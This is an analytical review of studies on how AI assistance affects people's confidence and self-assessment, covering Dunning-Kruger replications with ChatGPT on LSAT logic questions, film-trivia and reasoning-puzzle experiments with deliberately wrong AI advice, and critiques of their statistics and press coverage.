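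Some of the reported averages are also inconsistent. The unaided group's mean score is given as 9.71, but the 25 members who had taken the LSAT before averaged 9.50 and the other 182 averaged 9.52, so the mean should be about 9.52. The researchers' significance tests fit 9.71, which suggests the mistake is in the subgroup figures. If 9.52 were right, the unaided overestimate would be 4.1 points and AI users would look slightly better by comparison. In Study 1, the average scores for four styles of using the chatbot combine to 12.5 instead of the reported 12.98. Fernandes and colleagues put their data online, so others can check these figures.

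### Points or mistakes

AI users look worse than unaided people if the overestimate is measured as a share of the largest one possible, which is the number of questions they got wrong. AI users got 6.7 answers wrong on average but estimated only 2.9, so they overestimated their scores by 57 percent of the maximum. Unaided people got 10.3 wrong and estimated 6.4, so they overestimated by 38 percent of the maximum.

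| Study 2 | Wrong answers | Mistakes they allowed for | Unsuspected mistakes | Share unsuspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 6.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 57% |
| Without AI | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 38% |

The hard-easy effect gives some reason to take this measure seriously. People usually overestimate their scores less on easier tests. ChatGPT made this test much easier, yet the overestimate didn't shrink. The limit of 20 also holds down AI users' overestimates more, since many of them guessed close to it.

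However, if everyone overestimates their score by four points, anything that raises scores, including a good teacher or easier questions, will also raise the share of mistakes that go unsuspected. Both groups have about four hidden errors in twenty answers, but the share is the better guide to how far to trust an AI user's belief that an answer sheet is nearly perfect.

### What people misjudged

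Before and after the test in Study 1, participants estimated their score with AI, their score without it, and the score ChatGPT would get on its own.

| Average estimate, out of 20 | Before | After | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Own score without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | unknown (other unaided groups: 9.45 and 9.71) |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

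Most of the overestimation was present before participants saw any questions. They expected to score 3.0 points more than they did, and the gap rose to 3.5 points after they answered twenty questions with ChatGPT. This resembles the rational account, in which people who have only a vague impression of how they did stay close to their initial estimate.

Both before and after using AI, participants thought they would get 11.6 right without it. This was probably about two points too high, judging by the scores of other people who worked without AI, but there is no sign that an hour of using AI raised their opinion of their own ability. Some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, though.

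Their estimates of ChatGPT rose by more than a point. Part of that rise may not be real, because the reported spread is too wide for answers between 0 and 20, so a few people must have entered larger numbers. The second and top quartiles don't seem to have this problem, since their spreads are plausible, and the 81 people in them raised their estimate of ChatGPT from about 16.4 to 17.8.

ChatGPT alone got 13.65 right on average over 100 runs, slightly more than the people using it. Participants correctly ranked it higher, rating ChatGPT alone 1.2 points above themselves with ChatGPT. They overestimated their own scores with ChatGPT by 3.5 points and ChatGPT's score by 4.1. About 59 percent described relying heavily on the chatbot, for example by pasting in questions and accepting the replies, and for them, judging their own score was nearly the same as judging ChatGPT's. AI users may have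 overestimated their scores because they overrated ChatGPT, while unaided people overrated themselves. The similar size of the two errors doesn't prove that they have the same cause.

If so, the size of the error depends on how good the chatbot is. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 got 99.1 percent of 633 LSAT logic questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 98.0 percent, whereas ChatGPT-4o got 68 percent on Fernandes's questions. One model answered all 77 questions of a complete LSAT correctly. People who copied these models' answers would score 19 or 20 out of 20, so they could overestimate themselves by one point at most. An estimate of 17 or 18, which was far too high with ChatGPT-4o, would be too low. The four-point overestimate is specific to a model that made many mistakes and was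 better known for its abilities than its errors.

### Other experiments with unaided groups

In two other experiments from 2026, AI users did not misjudge themselves more than unaided people, although the researchers asked about different things.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems with or without access to large language models. Both groups were overconfident, and those with access were more confident throughout. But those with access were also better calibrated, because they scored higher at the same stated confidence, especially when they were at least moderately confident. Some of that advantage would appear even without better self-judgment, since a group that is right more often overall will tend to be right more often at any given level of confidence. The finding still goes against the idea that access to AI must widen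 the gap between confidence and scores.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students could also underestimate themselves. Students who had been given AI predicted that they would get 37.2 percent of a test right and a control group predicted 37.8 percent, but the actual average was 51.2 percent. Control students thought AI would raise their own scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the real gain was 3.9. Students in the AI group, most of whom had used it in an earlier session, predicted a gain of 3.0. Using the AI seems to have corrected students' inflated view of it, whereas the LSAT participants' view of ChatGPT became more inflated as they used it.

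### Headlines and the "decoupling" model

Aalto University's headline for the LSAT research said that AI use "makes us overestimate" our performance. The press release mentioned that half the participants worked without AI, but not how much they overestimated their scores. It suggested that AI users misjudged their scores because they relied on a single prompt and didn't engage with the problems. But participants without AI had to work through every problem themselves, and they misjudged their scores just as much. It is also less clear than the release implies that AI users relied on a single prompt. Participants in Study 1 sent 11,944 prompts, or 2.4 per question, though a few heavy users could have raised that average.

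News sites went further. *AI Is Causing a Grim New Twist on the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Landymore, 2025) introduced the research by claiming that AI is "making a Dunning-Kruger specimen out of everyone that uses them". Hudson's *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* also reported that everyone had overestimated their performance. An average overestimate doesn't show that everyone overestimated, and Fernandes and colleagues noted that some participants had estimated their scores very accurately. Neither article compared the AI users' error with the control group's.

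The headline of Live Science's *The more that people use AI* linked heavier use of AI to greater overestimation of people's "own abilities". The researchers had asked AI users how much they knew about AI, but hadn't compared heavy users with light ones. Participants' view of their own unaided ability had not changed.

Koch offered a more careful explanation of the findings, a model called "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling". In this model, AI improves what people produce much more than what they understand, and people judge themselves by what they produce, so their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. Koch illustrated the model with the figures from Study 1, a gain of about three points and an overestimate of about four, and concluded that "the self-assessment gap widens". But the gap widened only if it was smaller without AI, and in Study 2 people without AI overestimated their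 scores by 3.9 points. Koch mentioned that Study 2 included people with and without AI but did not report the unaided group's overestimate.

Study 2 fits the second part of Koch's model, since estimates rose almost exactly as much as scores. The third part is harder to test because it allows for both worse calibration and no change, so a large increase in overestimates would have supported it just as the equal overestimates in Study 2 do. Testing the first part requires measuring understanding, which Fernandes and colleagues didn't do.

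Koch defined calibration as agreement between confidence and a person's "actual competence", which a score achieved with AI doesn't measure. AI users in Study 2 estimated their scores with AI at 17.1, more than seven points above the roughly 9.7 they would probably have scored alone. That gap would show a large mismatch between confidence and competence only if they had been estimating their unaided ability. Participants in Study 1, who were asked about working alone, estimated 11.6.

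## Does AI erase the Dunning-Kruger pattern, and do AI-literate people misjudge themselves most?

The pattern shrank when people used ChatGPT but did not disappear. In both studies by Fernandes and colleagues, low-scoring AI users overestimated themselves more than high-scoring ones. People who claimed to know a lot about the technical side of AI also overestimated their scores slightly more than other AI users did. But nobody tested how much they really knew, or whether they would have overestimated themselves as much without AI.

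### How the pattern "vanished"

Fernandes and colleagues began with the traditional comparison of groups sorted by score. These are the results for the 246 AI users in Study 1:

| Group, by joint score | People | Average score, of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 110 | 10.82 | 15.35 | 4.53 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.39 | 3.39 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.40 | 2.40 |
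| Top | 22 | 16 | 17.68 | 1.68 |

The bottom group overestimated its score by almost three points more than the top group did, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. In Study 2, the gap between the bottom and top groups was 0.73 standard deviations among AI users and 1.42 among people working alone, so by that measure AI cut the pattern roughly in half.

The researchers looked further because general optimism alone might explain the gap. They concluded that the effect had disappeared after fitting the statistical model that also gave them their estimates of bias. In that model, a person with skill θ answers a question correctly with probability Φ(θ). The function Φ is z in reverse. It turns a distance from the middle of a bell curve back into a percentage, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The person then guesses a score as if the probability were

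Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here b is the bias, and σ is what Fernandes and colleagues call "noise", though in the formula it shrinks the differences between people's guesses. If σ is 2, two people whose skills differ by one unit make guesses that differ by half a unit. If σ is 1, guesses rise in step with skill and are all too high by the same amount, b. The researchers counted a group as showing the Dunning-Kruger effect only if b was above 0 and σ was above 1.

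| | σ with AI (95% range) | σ without AI (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1.01 (0.84–1.19) | 1.78 (1.69–1.88), from Jansen's participants |
| Study 2 | 1.13 (0.93–1.36) | 1.53 (1.18–1.96) |

With AI, σ was close to 1 in both studies, so the researchers wrote that AI had eliminated the effect.

This model can't test the insight claim because it assumes the noise-plus-bias account, giving everyone in a group the same σ and the same b. The σ of 1.78 among unaided people therefore doesn't show that the weakest were worse at judging themselves, and the lower σ of 1.01 among AI users doesn't show that ChatGPT removed that difference. Jansen and colleagues could test for such a difference because their model let the error rate vary with the score.

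In Study 2, σ was estimated at 1.13, and the true value was also probably above 1. The probability of that under the model was about 90 percent, below the researchers' threshold of 97.5 percent, but missing the threshold isn't evidence that σ is exactly 1.

The model produces the pattern even when σ is very close to 1. The table shows how much people at three skill levels would overestimate themselves, in points, given each group's middle estimates of b and σ.

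| Usual score, of 20 | Study 1, with AI | Jansen's participants, without AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +3.5 | +1.9 | +4.6 | +4.5 |
| 12 | +3.1 | +0.1 | +3.7 | +2.9 |
| 16 | +2.0 | −1.5 | +2.1 | +1.0 |

In every column, weaker people overestimate themselves more. The 20-point limit is enough to cause this. In Study 2, the difference between the first and last rows is 2.5 points with AI and 3.5 without. The pattern is therefore weaker with AI, but Aalto University's press release would lead a reader to expect no pattern.

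### Scores squeezed together

The four groups in Study 1 should have had about 61 people each, but they had 110, 59, 55 and 22 because so many people tied. Everyone in the second group got 14 questions right, everyone in the third got 15 and everyone in the top group got 16.

ChatGPT accounts for much of this crowding. It averaged 13.65 on its own, and about three quarters of people's prompts were close copies of the questions. When Fernandes and colleagues removed those prompts, only 3,074 of 11,944 remained. They also noted that 136 people beat ChatGPT, scoring 14, 15 or 16, and took this as a sign that some people and the chatbot did better together than the chatbot did alone. But some of ChatGPT's own runs must also have reached 14, or it could not have averaged 13.65.

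In the model, σ is the spread of people's skills divided by the spread of their guesses, so squeezing scores together lowers σ even if people judge themselves no better than before. Suppose two people's skills differ by 1.5 units and their guesses by 1, so that σ is 1.5. If using a chatbot brings their skills to 1 unit apart while their guesses stay 1 unit apart, σ falls to 1, although neither person has learned anything about themselves. The real calculation is more complicated because the model estimates each person's skill from both their score and their guess.

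The size of this effect can be estimated for Study 2. AI users' guesses rose by about 0.44 points for each extra point of score, so their difference scores fell by 0.56. Their scores had a standard deviation of 2.44 points, so someone one standard deviation below average overestimated by about 2.7 points more than someone one standard deviation above it (0.56 × 2 × 2.44). Among unaided people, the same gap was 5.1 points. If AI users' guesses had followed their scores only as loosely as unaided people's did, the gap would still have dropped to 3.5 because their scores were closer together. More than half of the reduction therefore came from compressed scores. The rest came from guesses that followed scores a little more closely, which could be a real improvement or chance.

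Koch considers the flattened pattern the most theoretically important finding. Koch's explanation is that AI makes everyone's output similar and that weak users gain confidence from output that looks good. The similarity in output fits the data well and is enough to flatten much of the pattern without the added confidence. With a newer model that makes almost no mistakes, there would be hardly any low scorers left to compare.

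### What a joint score measures

Sorting people by joint score also raises the question of what separates the bottom group from the top. The reported averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of reliability, using a shortcut known as KR-21:

reliability ≈ K/(K − 1) × [1 − M × (K − M) / (K × V)]

K is the number of questions, M is the average score and V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The term M × (K − M) / K is the variance that luck alone would produce if everyone had the same chance of getting each question right. For the AI users in Study 2, this term is 4.45 and the actual variance is 5.95, so luck could account for about three quarters of the variance in their scores.

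| Group | Average score | Variance | Variance from luck alone | KR-21 reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 12.98 | 8.29 | 4.56 | 0.47 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.31 | 5.95 | 4.45 | 0.27 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 12.89 | 5.00 | 0.64 |
| Jansen's participants, without AI | 9.45 | 12.89 | 4.98 | 0.65 |

These figures are probably too low. The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard, and the University of Florida's *Module 4 Resource Formulae for Reliability Studies* describes it as less accurate than the full calculation. Even the full calculation underestimates reliability, according to *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability*.

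The error may also be larger for AI users. If ChatGPT gets some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, the questions differ greatly in difficulty for anyone who copies its answers. If the share of people who got each question right had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the questions, reliability in Study 2 would be about 0.49 with AI and 0.75 without. The AI users' scores would still be less reliable, but by a smaller margin. The published data would allow an exact calculation.

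A more reliable joint score still wouldn't measure reasoning skill, which is the main problem. Two people who paste every question into ChatGPT get similar scores, even if one would have got 15 right alone and the other 6. The bottom group might contain people who ignored good advice, rushed, or happened to get worse replies from ChatGPT, whereas the bottom quartile in 1999 held people who were bad at logic.

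People still misjudged their joint scores, and those with the lowest scores were furthest off. But the studies never identified who was skilled, which weakens the claim that AI removes a difference in self-judgment between skilled and unskilled people. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledged that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware" instead of eliminating the effect.

### People who say they understand AI

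After the test, AI users in both studies answered 31 questions about their own AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal (judging AI and its output) and practical application. Of the three, technical understanding had the clearest link with overestimation.

| Correlation of self-rated technical understanding with | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed score | 0.17 | 0.18 |
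| Actual score | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Difference score | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average confidence in single answers | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | −0.10 | −0.21 |

The difference score contains the actual score, but its link with technical understanding is not an artifact of subtraction. Technical understanding comes from a separate questionnaire and had almost no relationship with the actual score. People who claimed more knowledge scored slightly lower, which accounts for at most about a fifth of the 0.21 and 0.20. Nearly all the rest comes from their higher guesses.

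The link is weak, however. A correlation of 0.2 means that technical understanding accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation. In Study 1, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated by about 4.3 points, and those one standard deviation below average by about 2.7. The other two parts of the questionnaire had even weaker correlations with the difference score, from 0.05 to 0.14, and only the highest was statistically significant. The researchers advised caution because the correlations were small.

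The press coverage was less careful. Futurism's *Mind Games* called the "AI literate" participants "the worst offenders", and Robin Welsch, the study's senior author, said in Aalto University's press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". "Brings" implies that knowing about AI causes overconfidence, but the questionnaire measured only how much people thought they knew. People who rate themselves generously on one question often do so on the next, so the correlation may only show that those who overrate their knowledge of AI also overrate their logic scores.

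The order of the questions may matter too. People rated their AI literacy after finishing the test and guessing their scores, so believing they had done well with ChatGPT may have made some feel more knowledgeable about AI.

The biggest gap is that Fernandes and colleagues didn't give the questionnaire to the unaided group. If people who rated their AI knowledge highly had also overestimated their scores without a chatbot, the finding would be about confident people rather than AI use. The questionnaire would have taken each unaided participant a few minutes.

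Aalto University described the literacy finding as "a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger Effect", and Hudson's headline repeated the idea. In a true reversal, the most skilled people would overestimate their results the most. But the people who claimed to understand AI did no better on the test than the others, and the best scorers overestimated themselves least. People who think they know a lot and overrate their results are much closer to the popular idea of the original effect.

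One finding on literacy doesn't depend on guessed scores. In Study 2, people who rated their technical understanding higher had lower metacognitive sensitivity, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. The correlation was −0.21. In Study 1 it was −0.10 and not significant, but a true correlation of about −0.15 could easily have produced both results.

Part of this may come from how people used the confidence scale. In Study 2, people who were more confident on average had lower sensitivity, perhaps because someone who rates every answer near 100 has little room to show any difference. Holding average confidence constant only reduces the correlation from −0.21 to about −0.17. The correlation is better evidence than the difference scores are that people who think they understand AI monitor their work with it less well. However, the effect is small, the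 scale is self-rated, and there was no unaided group for comparison.

### Sorting people by how much they overestimate

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), an older study, used the Dunning-Kruger effect to explain why people ignore good advice from AI. In the study, 249 people answered two batches of six logic questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. The system was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, people estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

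The researchers sorted people by their difference scores on the first batch and compared how they had used the AI's advice on that batch. The averages were:

| First batch | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of final answers correct | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong answer | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
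| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

They concluded that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI, and this costs them points. Koch repeats this interpretation.

Sorting people by how accurately they guessed their scores could by itself make overestimators appear to ignore the AI. Suppose two people each guess that they got four of the six questions right. On one question, both choose a wrong answer and the AI suggests the right one. The first person switches, gets four right and counts as accurate. The second doesn't switch, gets three right and counts as an overestimator. Both guessed the same score, but the second person ended up in the overestimating group because they ignored the AI.

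The last row of the table supports this explanation. Overestimators were the worst at sticking to a right answer when the AI was wrong, but they should have been the best if they trusted themselves too much. Sorting by the difference score, however, would collect people who lost points in any way, whether by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice.

He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-judgment. Between the batches, they gave a randomly chosen half of the participants a tutorial that showed the right answers to four questions and explained the participants' mistakes. Among the 87 people in this half who had misjudged their scores on the first batch, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, and the researchers called the tutorial highly effective. But they had left out everyone who guessed correctly the first time, and people selected for being wrong will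 usually be less wrong on the next attempt, even without a tutorial.

The scores moved the same way. People who had underestimated themselves got 73 percent right before the tutorial and 55 percent after it, while people who had overestimated themselves went from 46 to 51 percent. The average across everyone and both batches was 57 percent. He and colleagues suggested that the tutorial had hurt the underestimators, perhaps by making them overrate themselves or lose faith in the AI. But regression to the mean predicts both changes, because the underestimators were mostly people who had done well on six questions and the overestimators were mostly people who had done badly.

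The randomized comparison is a better test, and it showed no clear effect of the tutorial on scores or on how well people used the AI's advice. The researchers suggested that harm to one group had canceled out benefits to the other. They could have checked this by comparing underestimators who took the tutorial with underestimators who didn't, but they reported before-and-after results only for people who took it.

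They also reported that changes in self-assessment "accounted for" 59 percent of the improvement in overestimators' scores, based on a correlation of −0.77. The change in self-assessment is the change in guess minus the change in score, so this comparison also has the score on both sides. If people's guesses and scores had changed independently and by similar amounts, the correlation would have been about −0.71 even if the tutorial had no effect.

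Later research on the same question has not repeated the experiment. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports that less competent people underestimated the AI more, and suggests that this too might lead people to rely on it too little. The researchers said more work was needed to establish whether this underestimation plays any part in the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) reports one study of ways to identify people whose confidence matches their accuracy and another of how such confidence affects decisions made with AI. That is a different question from whether overestimators ignore good advice. The 2023 data could provide a fairer test. Participants who had no tutorial between the two batches could be sorted by their difference scores on one batch and compared on how they used the AI's advice in the other.

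## Does AI advice make people surer of wrong answers?

People who take a wrong answer from a chatbot tend to be about as sure of it as they would be of a right one. Whether AI advice leaves them more overconfident overall depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the experiments with the most dramatic results, researchers made the advice wrong half the time or almost always.

### Film trivia and "I don't know"

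Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any blank or write "I don't know." The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or with advice from StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash. They chose questions for which the model nearly always made up a wrong answer.

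In Study 1a the model answered live, but about a tenth of requests failed. In the later studies, people therefore saw one of three saved replies to each question. In Studies 2 to 4, some people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Study | People | AI advice | Money at stake | "I don't know", alone | "I don't know", with AI | Right, alone | Right, with AI |
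|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | Saved, on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | Saved, on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | Saved, on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | Saved, shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
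| | | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100 after each question. Without money at stake, people working alone averaged 29.6 and people with AI averaged 75.9. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

News coverage mixed results from these experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 percent, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, and confidence rose from 30 to 76. The drop in "I don't know" answers comes from Study 1b, and the drop in accuracy combines the unpaid groups of Studies 2 to 4. The rise in confidence comes from Study 2, where "I don't know" answers fell only from 17 to 1 percent, perhaps because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

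Money raised AI users' accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points in each study, and where people could choose whether to see the advice, they asked for it less often. But AI users still did worse than people working alone and still answered more than nine questions in ten.

This design avoids the problem with the 1999 graph, because the researchers assigned the advice at random and didn't sort anyone by score. The advice did raise people's confidence.

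In Study 2, people working alone were also well calibrated, even though people tend to be overconfident on hard questions. If confidence ratings are read as percentages, those working alone were 30 percent sure and got 28 percent right. AI users were 76 percent sure and got 10 percent right, an overestimate of 66 points.

### Choosing questions by their outcome

We can learn little from those 66 points about how well people judge AI in general. Suppose Maya uses a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time. She can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so she is 80 percent confident in every answer. Her measured calibration then depends entirely on which answers a researcher looks at.

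| Questions in the test | Chatbot right | Maya's confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 she asked | 80% | 80 | 0 |
| The 80 it got right | 100% | 80 | −20 |
| The 20 it got wrong | 0% | 80 | +80 |
| 2 it got right and 18 it got wrong | 10% | 80 | +70 |

Across all her questions, Maya trusts the chatbot exactly as much as she should. On a test made up mostly of its errors, she looks very overconfident, and the last row is close to the result of Study 2. Kruger and Dunning sorted people by their results, which put many unlucky students into the bottom quartile. Choosing questions because the AI fails on them similarly fills a test with wrong answers. In both cases, a belief that is reasonable on average looks like a serious error in a group selected for bad outcomes.

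Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose bad advice and didn't claim to measure AI's accuracy. They reasoned that people who follow usually wrong advice can't be sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people know, and the researchers never told participants which model they were using. Participants' trust probably came from experience with other chatbots, some of which would have been accurate enough to justify it. The researchers also put the six questions to newer models and printed the replies. By the study's answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, or 83 percent. A confidence of 76 would have been slightly too low for either model, although one set of replies is a small sample.

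The low accuracy of AI users also follows from the saved replies. Of the eighteen, only one, a green turtle, matches the answer key, and another, a white uniform with dark blue trim, matches it in part. Someone who copied the replies would have got between 6 and 11 percent right, and AI users without money at stake got between 7 and 11 percent. The result therefore shows how closely people followed the advice, but how much this lowered their scores depended on which replies the researchers selected. People working alone got more right, so some AI users must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

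Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for answering, so that they commit while knowing less. But a lower threshold isn't needed to explain the data. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays off on average for anyone who has a better than even chance of being right, and AI users with money at stake were 74 percent confident on average. Answering made sense given that confidence, but the confidence was too high, and they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people working alone. If AI did lower the threshold, AI users would answer more often than unaided people who were equally confident. The Study 2 data may allow that comparison.

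These people misjudged the model. They asked for its advice on an average of 5.4 of the 6 questions, so their confidence in an answer was mostly confidence in the model. Nobody asked them how well they would have done alone.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a less extreme mix of right and wrong advice. They gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

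In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the advice was wrong, they followed the advice 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

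Study 3, with 450 people, gave everyone access to the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, and asked for confidence in each answer.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Study 3 | 53% | 74% | 38% |

Study 3 provides the clearest evidence that AI can make people sure of wrong answers. People averaged 82 percent confidence with the chatbot available and 78 percent without it, and their confidence was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. They were overconfident by about 44 points on puzzles with bad advice and by about 8 on puzzles with good advice. The figures for good and bad advice include puzzles on which people didn't open the chat.

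Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, however, AI hardly changed people's overconfidence. With the chatbot available, they were right about 56 percent of the time and overconfident by 26 points, compared with 25 points on the puzzle without it. AI raised their confidence by about five points and their accuracy by about three, even though the researchers had made the chatbot wrong half the time.

The difference is larger in Study 1. People rated their overall confidence once, at the end, and averaged 77 with AI and 65 without, which was about 26 points too high for AI users and 20 for the others. But this result depends on the chatbot's error rate, which the researchers set. If the chatbot had always been right, AI users would have solved about 71 percent of the puzzles, and their confidence would have been only 6 points too high. On these figures, AI makes people more overconfident than they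 would be alone only if it is wrong on more than about a third of the puzzles. This assumes that AI users would be equally confident at any error rate. In Study 1, their confidence fell by only about one point for each additional wrong piece of advice, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

The 80 percent figure also overstates how often people surrendered their own judgment. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are already tempted to give, and people working alone failed more than half of the puzzles, so some of those who "followed" bad advice would have given the same answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also counted everyone who adopted the chatbot's wrong answer as surrendering, including anyone who checked its reasoning and found it convincing.

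In Study 3, about half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20 percent in the other group. Because the same participants got both the payment and the feedback, we can't tell which one helped.

Shaw and Nave interpret their findings as evidence of a third system of thinking, alongside intuition and deliberation, that operates outside the brain. A Wharton Executive Education (2026) summary for managers calls it no less influential than the other two. The experiments measure how often people copy a chatbot's answers and how sure they are afterward. The results would look the same if people simply trusted a tool that is usually right. Shaw and Nave note that deferring to a better system can be rational.

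### Long explanations and lost doubts

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones by how they sound. The 301 participants read answers that three language models had given to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right, so they were judging only the tool.

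In the first experiment, participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, scoring about 0.6 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 that Fernandes and colleagues used. People in that research judged their own logic answers about as well, with or without ChatGPT. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about uncertainty that didn't reach the reader.

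In the second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Participants gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure."

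Steyvers and colleagues also selected their questions to cover the full range of the models' internal confidence, so doubtful answers were well represented and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. This selection probably exaggerates how much people overrate these models in ordinary use. It doesn't affect the finding about length, because explanations of every length appeared with the same questions.

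The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer that the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, but the result suggests that some overconfidence in chatbots comes from how they phrase their answers rather than from a failing in the reader.

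### When confidence spreads to the person

People's confidence in themselves can shift too. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 Americans guess from facts such as age, education and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, 40 alongside an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was a conventional statistical program, not a chatbot, and it displayed a confidence level with each prediction. It was well calibrated, with 80 percent of its answers right and an average confidence of 80.4 percent. Participants were right about 64 percent of the time on their own.

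Even in the middle stage, participants gave their own guess and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's, so the ratings measure confidence in themselves, not in the AI. During that stage, their confidence moved closer to the AI's average of 80 percent, and it stayed closer afterward, while their accuracy didn't change. That level of confidence suited the AI's accuracy. But most participants, though less sure than the AI, were already surer than their own accuracy justified, so moving toward it made their calibration worse.

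Telling participants after each question whether they had been right weakened the shift. With this feedback, their confidence before and after working with the AI did not clearly differ.

The evidence that the AI caused the shift is incomplete, because every participant saw the same AI with the same average confidence, and no group made all 120 guesses without one. Most people started below the AI's 80 percent, so anything that made them more comfortable with the task would also have moved their confidence toward the AI's. Li and colleagues acknowledged that something else could have raised confidence. They also pointed out that some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, which greater comfort wouldn't explain. But regression to the mean would also lower the confidence of the most confident people and raise that of the least confident. A second group with an AI that displayed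 60 percent confidence would have tested whether people were moving toward the AI's confidence.

One of their analyses repeats a problem from the Dunning-Kruger literature. Among the 201 people who were overconfident but less sure than the AI, those whose confidence was closest to the AI's had the worst calibration. The correlation between calibration error and distance from the AI was −0.80 after allowing for accuracy. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because if two such people are equally accurate, the more confident one is both closer to the AI and further above their own accuracy. Confidence is used to calculate both measures, as the test score is in the 1999 graph.

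Handing over more of a task to AI doesn't always make people overconfident. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, gave people diagnostic decisions to make with AI support for memory, for judgment or for both. Confidence matched accuracy best among people working without support. Those who handed over judgment became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgment became underconfident. People can become underconfident because they feel less sure or because their accuracy rises faster than their confidence, so this result alone doesn't show that handing over both made them feel less sure.

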